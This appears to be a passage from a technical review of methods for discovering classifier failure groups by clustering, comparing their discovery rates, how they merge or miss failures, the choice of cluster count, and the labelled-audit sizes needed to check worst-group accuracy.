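These scores measure how often a method finds a planted failure, but not how many of its other clusters are false alarms. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, using SpotCheck, which generates images of simple shapes. The classifier has to tell whether an image contains a square. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as the background or the colour of a circle, and each failure is a combination of five to seven of them.

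To plant a failure, Plumb and colleagues gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. They trained 100 classifiers this way, each with one to three planted failures. The classifiers were close to 0% accurate on the planted groups and about 99% accurate on other images, which rules out other large failures.

Here, a cluster belongs to a planted failure if at least 80% of the cluster's images come from that failure. A method recovers a failure if the clusters that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the failure's images. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that a method recovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of the method's clusters that belong to no planted failure.

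This definition is much stricter than the one used for Domino, and more informative about estimates of accuracy. In the earlier example of a classifier that is 40% accurate on a minority and 98% accurate on the majority, a cluster with 80% precision would overstate the minority accuracy by about 12 points. GEORGE's cluster for blond men, with a precision of 0.14, would not count as belonging to that group.

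Plumb and colleagues also introduced PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's last-layer activations to two coordinates, adds the classifier's confidence in the true class as a third, and clusters the result with a Gaussian mixture. They compared it with Domino and two older methods, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight looks for regions of feature space with high loss, and Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network. The last column comes from a later test on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

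| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false discovery rates are somewhat flattering, because they leave out every classifier for which a method recovered nothing.

As the number of failures per classifier rose from one to three, every method's discovery rate fell and false discoveries became more common. Plumb and colleagues warn that results from earlier tests, which mostly planted one failure at a time, were probably too optimistic.

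The methods' results also depended heavily on their settings. In a tuning experiment, Spotlight recovered 88% of failures with a minimum cluster weight of 0.01 or 0.02, but less than 50% with 0.005 or 0.04. Plumb and colleagues chose the settings using 20 extra classifiers with known failures, which a developer would not have.

### How failures go missing

PlaneSpot often missed failures because it merged several into one cluster. On average, 57% of the images in a missed failure were in clusters that combined several planted failures. Most of the rest were in clusters with too many images from outside any failure. Plumb and colleagues inspected the two-dimensional maps for the ten classifiers with the most merging, and the merged failures were clearly separate in eight of them. The clustering algorithm therefore merged failures that could be separated using the features.

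A developer can still tell from a merged cluster that something is wrong, because the classifier does badly on every group in it. But the accuracy measured on the cluster is an average over those groups. If the classifier is 20% accurate on 50 of the images and 60% accurate on the other 50, its accuracy on the cluster is 40%, which is 20 points too high for the worse group. The developer may also fix one problem without noticing the other.

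The opposite can also happen, when one failure splits into several clusters. One COCO classifier did badly on ties without people, and this group included images of cats wearing ties, which were far from the rest in feature space. Splitting does less damage to the accuracy estimate, since each part still has low accuracy, but it can mislead people about the cause. Plumb and colleagues describe a Domino test where the planted failure was people wearing glasses but the cluster showed only men wearing glasses, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier had a gender bias.

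Rare failures are harder to find. Failures defined by more features occur in fewer images, and every method except Spotlight recovered fewer of them. Natural failures may not form a cluster. On a COCO map, images of frisbees without dogs or people looked like scattered outliers. A Gaussian mixture would probably assign these images to neighbouring clusters, and DBSCAN could discard them as noise.

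Clustering cannot recover a failure if the features don't encode what its examples have in common. All four methods did worse on SpotCheck failures that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that heatmaps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or position, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature. For example, some classifiers for collapsed lungs rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers therefore miss untreated patients, whose X-rays have no drain for a heatmap to highlight.

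As with the colours that TOFU could not distinguish, every cluster can have good accuracy even though the model fails on some examples, if the features don't encode what those examples share. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security when it misses failures, and say that developers still need to test on representative data with accurate labels.

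### Are planted failures too easy?

PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 88% on SpotCheck to 48% on COCO, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% for the COCO photographs. Some of the drop may be unfair to the methods, because a classifier trained on photographs also has natural failures that weren't planted, and the test gives no credit for finding those.

Planted failures in SpotCheck are also unusually severe. The classifier gets almost every image in the planted group wrong, so its confidence in the true class is almost enough to identify the group. In the tuning experiment, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 57% when it didn't use confidence and 95% when it gave confidence a small weight.

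Natural failures can be much milder. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new images each of tench held by people, tench in nets and tench underwater. The classifier recognised all the held tench, 98% of those in nets and 88% of those underwater. The failure was therefore narrower than "tench that nobody is holding", and the gap between held and underwater tench was only 12 points, which is uncertain with so few images.

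How the researchers planted the failures may also favour some methods. A classifier that learns wrong labels for one combination of features has to encode that combination, which makes it easier to find in the classifier's own activations. A natural failure, though, may occur because the classifier never learned to distinguish the group. This may partly explain why Domino did better on SpotCheck with the classifier's activations (80%) than with CLIP embeddings (64%), the reverse of its result on photographs. Another plausible reason, given by Plumb and colleagues, is that CLIP learned mainly from photographs and may represent artificial shapes poorly.

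Gentler ways of planting failures were unreliable. Mislabelling half of the group's images produced all the intended failures in 36 of 50 classifiers, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the group out of training never worked, because the classifiers generalised to it.

Discovery rates on SpotCheck are therefore poor predictors of how many natural failures a method will find. The trends are more trustworthy, since discovery rates on COCO also fell when there were several failures at once and when the failures were more specific. GEORGE's biopsy group shows that clustering can find a natural failure nobody was looking for, but we can't tell from this one success how many other failures clustering missed.

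### What people conclude from a cluster

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, trained an ordinary classifier on COCO without planting any failures, then showed groups of its images to 15 computer science students. Each group came from Domino, came from PlaneSpot, or was a random sample of misclassified images. For each group, the students saw 20 images and wrote a description, such as "broccoli on pizza", of where they thought the classifier did badly.

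Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random misclassified images | 35% |
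| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random images was statistically significant. Domino may have had a small advantage, because Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find matching images and Domino clusters images by their CLIP embeddings. Still, PlaneSpot recovered more of the planted COCO failures than Domino, so recovering planted failures does not guarantee that people will understand the clusters.

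A group could look coherent without leading to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups (61%). Johnson and colleagues explain that this happens because the methods look for groups with many errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of zebras standing near people. A method that collects only the other 10% produces a coherent group with an accuracy of 0%, but the obvious description, "zebras near people", is wrong because the classifier recognises most of them. This is a serious problem for pseudo-worst-group accuracy, which would be 90 points too low as an estimate for zebras near people.

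People also described the same group differently. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. A developer should therefore test the description on new images before acting on a cluster.

### When a minority has ten examples

The planted groups in these tests had to be large enough to measure. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case in their 2026 reproducibility study. They used only 1,000 images for most of their datasets, with ten in each minority group, eight for training and two for validation. They compared several ways of correcting a classifier but only one way of finding groups, SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps much as ExMap does. They knew of no other broadly suitable method apart from labelling by hand.

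The table shows some of the minority groups for which SpRAy gave usable labels. The precision figures come from the paper, and recall can be calculated from the group sizes.

| Minority group | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright squares on a bright background | 10 | 11 | 82% | 90% |
| Unsmiling faces with a bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 20% | 60% |
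| Smiling faces with a faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 58% | 70% |
| Cancerous tissue from the rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% | 90% |
| Small growing ovarian follicles | 114 | 145 | 63% | 81% |

A developer probably couldn't expect results this good. Automatic clustering with k-means, DBSCAN and two other algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results.

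SpRAy failed completely on both versions of the blond-hair task, where the heatmaps clustered by background colour instead of gender. On one version of the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the classifier may have relied on it. A test that scores only the planted feature counts finding the bar as a miss.

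Poor groups made the corrections less effective. The next table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five datasets for which SpRAy's labels were good enough to use. Both ClArC methods estimate the direction in feature space that represents the unstable feature. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for being sensitive to it.

| Correction | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
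|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8% | 48.4% |

Without any correction, the average was 22.3%, so even the imperfect groups helped. But the averages exclude the datasets on which SpRAy failed, and the effect of replacing true labels with SpRAy labels varied widely across the others. With group DRO, the result rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on the watermarked faces but fell from 75.6% to 38.6% on the tissue images.

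Delzer and Bender blame much of this instability on the size of the minority groups. Each has only two validation images, so accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Better clustering would not help, because the true groups have the same problem.

Bender and colleagues point out that several unstable features make the shortage worse. Suppose a class has 500 images and two independent unstable features, and each feature's usual link to the label fails in 2% of images. We would expect both links to fail in only 0.2 images.

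Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a correction method that uses no group labels, did best in these experiments, raising average worst-group accuracy to 64.1% on the same five datasets. It changes an image until the classifier changes its prediction, then asks an expert whether the true class has changed too. If the true class is the same, the changed image is added to the training data with its original label. The comparison is not quite equal, because the "expert" was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have.

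### Language-model test questions

Researchers have begun to group language-model test questions in similar ways to find which skills a model lacks. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted weaknesses by choosing a set of skills and simulating a model that fails more often on questions that need them. Their method has a language model describe the skill behind each question, then clusters embeddings of the descriptions with k-means. On mathematics problems and user conversations, it recovered the planted weaknesses more precisely and completely than two earlier methods. But the planted weaknesses were skills described in words, so this test favours a method that clusters such descriptions.

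In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) tested whether groups inferred from some models' failures help diagnose another model. He took 2,664 questions from six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model got wrong. He clustered them mainly by which of 18 models failed on each question, with a small weight on the text. This gave 25 clusters and left 3% of the questions unclustered. Clustering by the text alone left 45% unclustered, so a question's wording seems to be a poor guide to which models will fail on it.

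Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of questions to rank the clusters by how badly the left-out model did on them. He compared this ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.81 with 50 questions spread across the clusters, 0.64 with 50 spread across the six original tests, and 0.34 with 50 chosen at random.

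That advantage disappeared with larger samples. With 100 questions, spreading them across the original tests did slightly better than using the clusters (0.76 compared with 0.74), and with 500 questions another sampling method recovered the ranking perfectly. The clusters therefore help mainly when only a small sample of questions can be tested.

The "true" weaknesses in this experiment are also the model's failure rates on the inferred clusters. A high tau means that a few questions are enough to estimate those rates. It can't reveal a weakness that the clusters missed or merged with something else. *EvalTree* and the image experiments test for such weaknesses by planting failures in advance.

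## How many clusters to use, and over-fitting to the clustering

PlaneSpot often missed failures because it merged several of them into one cluster. Using more clusters might separate them, but each cluster would contain fewer validation examples, so chance would have more influence on the lowest cluster accuracy. A developer who uses the clusters to train or select models also risks improving the score on the clusters while the true worst-group accuracy stays the same or falls.

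### How the methods form their groups

| Method | What forms the groups | Within each class? | Number of groups | Same source for training and validation groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Unstable features learned on a source task | Yes | Fixed at two per class | Yes, the same representation |
| GEORGE | Last-layer activations, usually reduced to one or two numbers | Yes | Silhouette score, starting from 2 to 10 per class | Yes, the same clusters |
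| GramClust | Gram matrices (image style) | No, combined with the classes afterwards | Fixed at two clusters | Yes, the same clusters |
| ExMap | Heatmaps | No, combined with the classes afterwards | Eigengap rule | Yes, both from the validation data |
| GraSP | Gradients of the loss | Yes | Follows from DBSCAN's settings, chosen by silhouette score | Yes, the same method |
| XRM | Mistakes of twin networks on held-out examples | Yes | Always two per class | Yes, the same twins |
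| Neural classification trees | Mistakes of a briefly trained network | Yes | Two per class for scoring | Yes, the tree's own branches |
| EVaLS | Loss for training, EIIL for validation | Yes | Two per class | No |

Two groups per class matches how people have annotated Waterbirds and CelebA. Bao and colleagues chose two after preliminary experiments on medical abstracts, then used it for every transfer, including the digits with five colours. With a fixed number, the developer has nothing to tune, but two groups per class cannot separate several unrelated failures.

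### Too few clusters and too many

If there are too few clusters, a minority group shares its cluster with many majority examples, which dilute the model's errors on the minority and make the model look better than it is. Too many clusters make the model look worse than it is, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be low by chance.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 examples and a model is 90% accurate on every kind of example. No clustering of the inputs can then find a real failure, so we can treat the clusters as random. With k clusters of equal size, each has 1,000/k examples, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 × √(k/1,000). By the normal approximation, the expected lowest accuracy is

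$$0.9 - 0.3\, c_k \sqrt{\frac{k}{1000}}$$

where c_k is how many standard deviations below the mean the lowest of k random draws falls on average. It is 0.56 for 2 clusters, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 examples belong to a minority group on which the model is 60% accurate, and that the clustering keeps them together as far as the cluster size allows. The last column of the table gives the expected accuracy on the cluster with the most minority examples.

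| Clusters | Examples in each | Lowest accuracy if no group fails | Accuracy on the minority's cluster if one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 100 | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 50 | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 20 | 75% | 60% |

With two clusters, a serious failure lowers the accuracy on its cluster by so little that a developer would probably miss it. Twenty clusters are ideal here, but only because the minority happens to have exactly 50 examples. With 50 clusters, two contain only minority examples, and the lower of their two measured accuracies averages about 54%, which is too low even for the group that actually fails.

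A lowest cluster accuracy of 75% is therefore a sign of a real problem if there are 10 clusters, but with 50 clusters we would expect it even from a model with no failing group. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly lower figure for 50 clusters, about 73%, because a cluster's accuracy can fall further below 90% than it can rise above it.

The noise also affects model selection. If many equally good models made independent mistakes, the standard deviation of their lowest cluster accuracies would be about 1 point with 2 clusters, 2 points with 10 and 3 points with 50. Real models share many of their mistakes, so their lowest accuracies differ less than this. Even so, a developer with 50 clusters would have trouble detecting an improvement of two or three points.

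Even with four annotated groups, chance can determine which one comes out worst. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies coverage, which is how often a set of candidate labels includes the right one. When each group had its own threshold for including a label, the group that was most often worst was worst in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely to be worst. The paper therefore reports worst-group coverage without identifying the group.

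Averaging over several of the worst groups can reduce the noise. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) used style transfer to build image datasets in which 20 classes each appear in 20 styles, for 400 groups per dataset. They proposed tuning hyperparameters by the average accuracy of the M worst groups, and found that with many groups this led to better final worst-group accuracy than tuning by the single worst group. These groups were known, and inferred ones might behave differently. Averaging also brings back some dilution, since one cluster with 60% accuracy and four with 85% average 80%.

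### Two experiments on the number of clusters

Bao and colleagues varied the number of clusters per class on ASK2ME, the dataset of medical abstracts. Using more clusters made TOFU's accuracy vary less but hardly raised or lowered it overall. They say this is unsurprising because a single attribute, whether the abstract is about breast cancer, causes most of the bias. They expect more clusters to help on tasks with more complicated biases, but this experiment doesn't test that.

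The lower variance is consistent with the calculation above, because the calculation is about noise in the validation score, while Bao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the classifiers that came out of training and selection. The ASK2ME validation sets have 948 and 879 abstracts, about as many as in the example, so the lowest cluster accuracy probably became noisier as they added clusters, but this evidently did not harm the classifiers much.

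Sohoni and colleagues tried a wider range with GEORGE on the digit task in which most of the 8s are missing from training. They replaced the automatic choice with a fixed number of clusters per class:

| Clusters per class | True worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

For comparison, standard training reached 93.9%, GEORGE with an automatically chosen number of clusters 95.7%, and group DRO with the true groups 96.8%. Five clusters worked best, which matches the five different digits in each class. Ten did almost as well, but with 100 clusters GEORGE did three points worse than standard training. Sohoni and colleagues saw similar trends on their other datasets.

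They attribute the decline to the clusters becoming fragmented and less meaningful. Noisy checkpoint selection may also have contributed, since with 200 clusters each one has only 60 validation images on average. The experiment changes the training and validation clusters together, so it cannot separate the two causes. They also do not report the lowest cluster accuracies.

In both experiments, using moderately too many clusters did little harm to training. Using the lowest cluster accuracy as an estimate calls for more caution, because in the example above even 10 clusters made a model with no failing group look almost five points worse than it was.

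### Choosing the number by stability

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. Statisticians have also developed an approach that does not depend on the clusters' shape, in which they repeat the clustering on random parts of the data and favour numbers of clusters for which the results agree.

Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, turn this into a standard procedure. For each number of clusters, it works as follows:

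1. Draw two random subsamples of the data and cluster each one separately.
2. Compare the two results on the examples that are in both subsamples, using the adjusted Rand index. This is the stability score.
3. Train a classifier to predict the first subsample's cluster labels, and apply it to the examples left out of that subsample.
4. Cluster those left-out examples directly, and compare the result with the predictions. This is the generalisability score.
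5. Repeat all this many times and average the scores.

The procedure then picks the largest number of clusters whose average score is within one standard error of the best. Wycik and colleagues recommend using stability first and checking generalisability if the result looks too simple. Generalisability matters for pseudo-groups in particular because several of the methods above find clusters in the training data and then assign validation examples to them.

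They tested the procedure on six kinds of synthetic data, each with five true clusters. It did about as well as the silhouette score on simple round clusters, and better on clusters with curved shapes or many extreme values. They also tested it on measurements of bone-marrow cells that experts had sorted into 14 populations. The procedure gave 10 clusters and the silhouette score gave 7. The 10 clusters matched the experts' populations better. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.78 or 0.84, depending on which of the procedure's two scores was used, compared with at most 0.63 for the silhouette score and three similar measures.

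Stability might also help with choosing a representation, since the silhouette score favored the wrong features on CelebA. The stability score compares only the resulting partitions, so differences in the number of dimensions do not distort it as they do the silhouette score. But Wycik and colleagues developed it for biological data and did not test it on a classifier's failures.

A model does not necessarily fail on a stable cluster. GEORGE's split between skin-lesion images with and without a coloured patch is extremely stable, yet the classifier performs best on the images with patches. Wycik and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, because very simple partitions can be stable without revealing anything useful.

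Requiring stability could also remove real failures. GEORGE found the group of biopsy cases in only 70% of runs and the barred 7s in 60%, although the classifier did badly on both. Subsampling also leaves fewer examples of rare groups. Half of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 28 waterbirds on land, and the adjusted Rand index would barely change if they moved to another cluster. Wycik and colleagues also compute a stability score for each cluster, which would be more informative about a small group.

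Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, recommend repeating an analysis with different algorithms, settings and data preparation, in addition to resampling. A real finding should usually survive these changes. They also warn against choosing settings by looking at the data or by how well the results agree with prior knowledge, since both introduce subjective bias. By that standard, GEORGE's cluster splitting is questionable because Sohoni and colleagues tuned it by looking at plots, and so are the boundaries that Delzer and Bender drew by hand.

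### Minimum sizes and confidence intervals

Setting a minimum cluster size prevents the worst noise. When a hard branch of a neural classification tree has fewer than 20 training examples, Garg and colleagues merge it into the easy branch beside it. They also compute pseudo-worst-group accuracy on the second-stage branches, even when the tree has split further, so that each group is large enough to measure accuracy on.

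A group of 20 still gives a noisy estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points. A minimum size can also hide a real minority. Garg and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST has 20 minority groups with an average of about 13 training images each, so a perfect clustering would violate a minimum of 20. Their trees avoid this only because each hard branch combines four unusual colours, for a total of about 54 images.

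Confidence intervals help a developer judge whether a cluster's low accuracy is due to chance, if they account for the number of clusters. If a developer calculates an ordinary 95% interval for each of 50 clusters, we would expect two or three to miss the true accuracy, and the cluster with the lowest accuracy is likely to be one of them. To keep the chance that any interval misses at about 5%, the intervals have to extend about 3.3 standard errors each way instead of 2.

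In the case with 1,000 examples, the model would then have to score below about 68% on a cluster of 20 to give evidence that it is less than 90% accurate there. With 10 clusters of 100, the threshold is about 82%, so the diluted minority cluster, at 75%, would fall below it. A simpler alternative is to find the worst cluster on one half of the validation data and measure its accuracy on the other half. The search does not bias the second measurement, but that measurement uses half as many examples.

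Neither remedy reduces dilution. For the standard classifier on CelebA, the estimate from the clusters is 16 points too high. Sohoni and colleagues report a 95% interval across training runs that extends only 2.5 points either way, so the error was similar from run to run.

### How a model over-fits to the clustering

Most of the methods in the comparison use groups from the same source to train and validate a model. Group DRO then improves accuracy on the same clusters that the validation score measures. This is harmless if the clusters match the true groups. If they don't, training can raise accuracy on the clusters, and therefore the validation score, without helping the minority.

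Sohoni and colleagues compared the lowest cluster accuracy with the true worst-group accuracy on validation data throughout training. The lowest cluster accuracy usually followed worst-group accuracy closely, except on CelebA when they clustered the classifier's own features.

Tuning many settings by the same score adds a second kind of over-fitting. Garg and colleagues ran 50 to 100 trials per dataset. The first 20 used random settings, and a search algorithm then concentrated on settings similar to those that had scored well, some of which had probably done so by luck.

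The earlier example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each 90% accurate on every kind of example, and scores them on 10 random clusters of 100. The average score is 85%, but the best of the 100 scores is about 89% if the models' mistakes are independent. The developer would appear to gain four points by picking the best-scoring model, even though the models are equally good. In practice, shared mistakes would make the effect smaller.

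The same effect appears whenever one dataset both selects and scores a model. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) states it as an inequality for the estimated errors R̂ of several candidates a:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat{R}_a\right] \le \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R}_a\right]$$

On average, the winner's estimated error is no higher than the expected error of the best single candidate, and it is usually lower. The paper avoids this downward bias on medical data by choosing between candidates with one set of patients and scoring the winner on different patients.

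We can't tell from Garg and colleagues' results how much their models over-fitted. After tuning, pseudo-worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 16 points below true worst-group accuracy, so any upward bias from the search was smaller than the downward bias from hard examples. The tuned trees also had good true worst-group accuracy. To detect over-fitting, they would have to compare pseudo and true worst-group accuracy across all the trials.

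*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) shows that a selection score can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. It selects the strength of a correction using an information measure that needs no group labels. Compared with models given the same amount of ordinary further training, the selected models scored higher on this measure and gained 2.1 points of average accuracy, but lost 12.6 points of worst-group accuracy (interval 3.7 to 21.6). The measure is not a cluster accuracy, so this does not show that pseudo-groups would fail in the same way. But a developer who saw only the score on this measure and the average accuracy would have been confident in the wrong model. The paper advises leaving the correction off unless there is a labelled audit set or an information requirement fixed in advance.

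Over-fitting can also occur within a single training run if an algorithm repeatedly looks for the worst group. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies algorithms that find a group on which the current model does badly, correct the model there and then search again. Each search uses the same sample, so later corrections increasingly fit chance patterns in it. The paper's method adds random noise to each comparison, which limits how much any one example can influence the choice of group. This improves the theoretical bound on each group's excess error from a rate of n^−1/3 to n^−2/5, where n is the number of examples. Halving the bound then takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 8 times. The groups in this study are known in advance, and whether similar noise would help when selecting models by inferred groups is an open question.

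### Checking with other groups

Scoring the selected model on a second clustering that was not used in training or selection can show whether the model over-fit to the first. Changing only the random seed tests whether the result depends on the seed. Neither clustering will separate out a failure that the features don't encode, so clustering a different representation is a stronger check.

Sohoni and colleagues provide a partial test of this. On CelebA, the standard classifier's lowest cluster accuracy was 23 points lower with clusters of BiT embeddings than with clusters of its own kind of features. A developer who saw that gap would have had reason not to rely on either figure, but could not have told which was closer to the true value. The classifier also had not trained on either set of clusters, so the comparison doesn't test whether a second clustering would expose over-fitting to the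 first.

Garg and colleagues repeated their selection with five seeds, which changed both the model and its groups. On Waterbirds and on the digits with few 8s, they selected one tree depth with three seeds and the other with two. The two depths differ in true worst-group accuracy by less than 1.5 points on these datasets. On CelebA, where the shallower tree is 4 points better, they selected it with four of the five seeds. Getting different selections from different seeds may therefore be a useful sign that the score cannot separate two options.

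Another check compares the clusters with random groups of the same sizes. A developer can shuffle the cluster assignments within each class, record the lowest accuracy among the shuffled groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the lowest accuracy among the real clusters is no lower than most of the shuffled results, the clustering has not found a failure. The check requires no normal approximation and works with clusters of unequal size. It is uninformative when the clusters come from the same model's mistakes, because they will have low accuracy by construction.

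Researchers have used random groups mainly as a control for training, as in the experiments with GEORGE and XRM. A similar control would be just as useful for model selection. Selecting models by random groups in effect means selecting by average accuracy within each class, with added noise. If the inferred groups don't lead to a better choice of model than random groups on a benchmark with known groups, they have contributed nothing to selection.

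### How large a labelled audit has to be

The most direct check is to label the groups in a small sample and measure accuracy on the minority. When researchers tested this for selecting Just Train Twice models, 119 labelled images from the balanced Waterbirds set were enough, but half as many were not.

To measure accuracy on a group to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

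$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, A(1-A)}{0.1^2}$$

labelled examples from that group, where A is the true accuracy. This gives 96 examples if A is 50%, 92 if it is 60% and 61 if it is 80%. About 100 labelled minority examples are therefore enough whatever the accuracy. Such an audit would easily have exposed GEORGE's 16-point error on CelebA, whose validation set contains 182 blond men.

A developer has to label far more than 100 examples to find 100 from a minority group. At the proportions in the training data, even a developer who searched only the relevant class would have to label a random sample of about 1,900 waterbirds to find 96 on land, or about 1,700 blond faces to find 96 men.

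Inferred groups can reduce this work. Labelling only the faces in GEORGE's best cluster for blond men, which has a precision of 0.14, would take about 690 labels. The BiT cluster, with a precision of 0.93, would take just over 100. The men in a cluster may be harder to classify than those outside it, so an audit of the cluster alone can be biased. If the cluster's recall is r, the bias is

$$(1-r)\,(A_{\text{inside}} - A_{\text{outside}})$$

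where the two accuracies are those on minority examples inside and outside the cluster. With GEORGE's recall of 0.88, the bias can never exceed 12 points, and it would be 6 points if the two accuracies differed by 50. With the BiT cluster's recall of 0.68, it could be as large as 32 points. The cheaper audit is therefore the riskier one, unless the developer also labels some faces from outside the cluster.

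Comparing two models can take fewer labels if both run on the same examples, because only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If the models differ in this way on 20% of the minority and are about equally accurate overall, 77 examples are enough to measure the difference to within 10 points. Two separate samples could need up to 192 examples each.

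A developer can also over-fit to an audit set by consulting it after every trial. Zhang and colleagues point to the same problem on public leaderboards, where repeated evaluation on a fixed test set gradually makes the scores unreliable. *Fisher-Glass Learning* describes a safer procedure, in which researchers finalize every decision made without group labels before they look at the labels. The audit then doesn't influence the choice of model, but it evaluates that model only on the attributes that someone thought to label.
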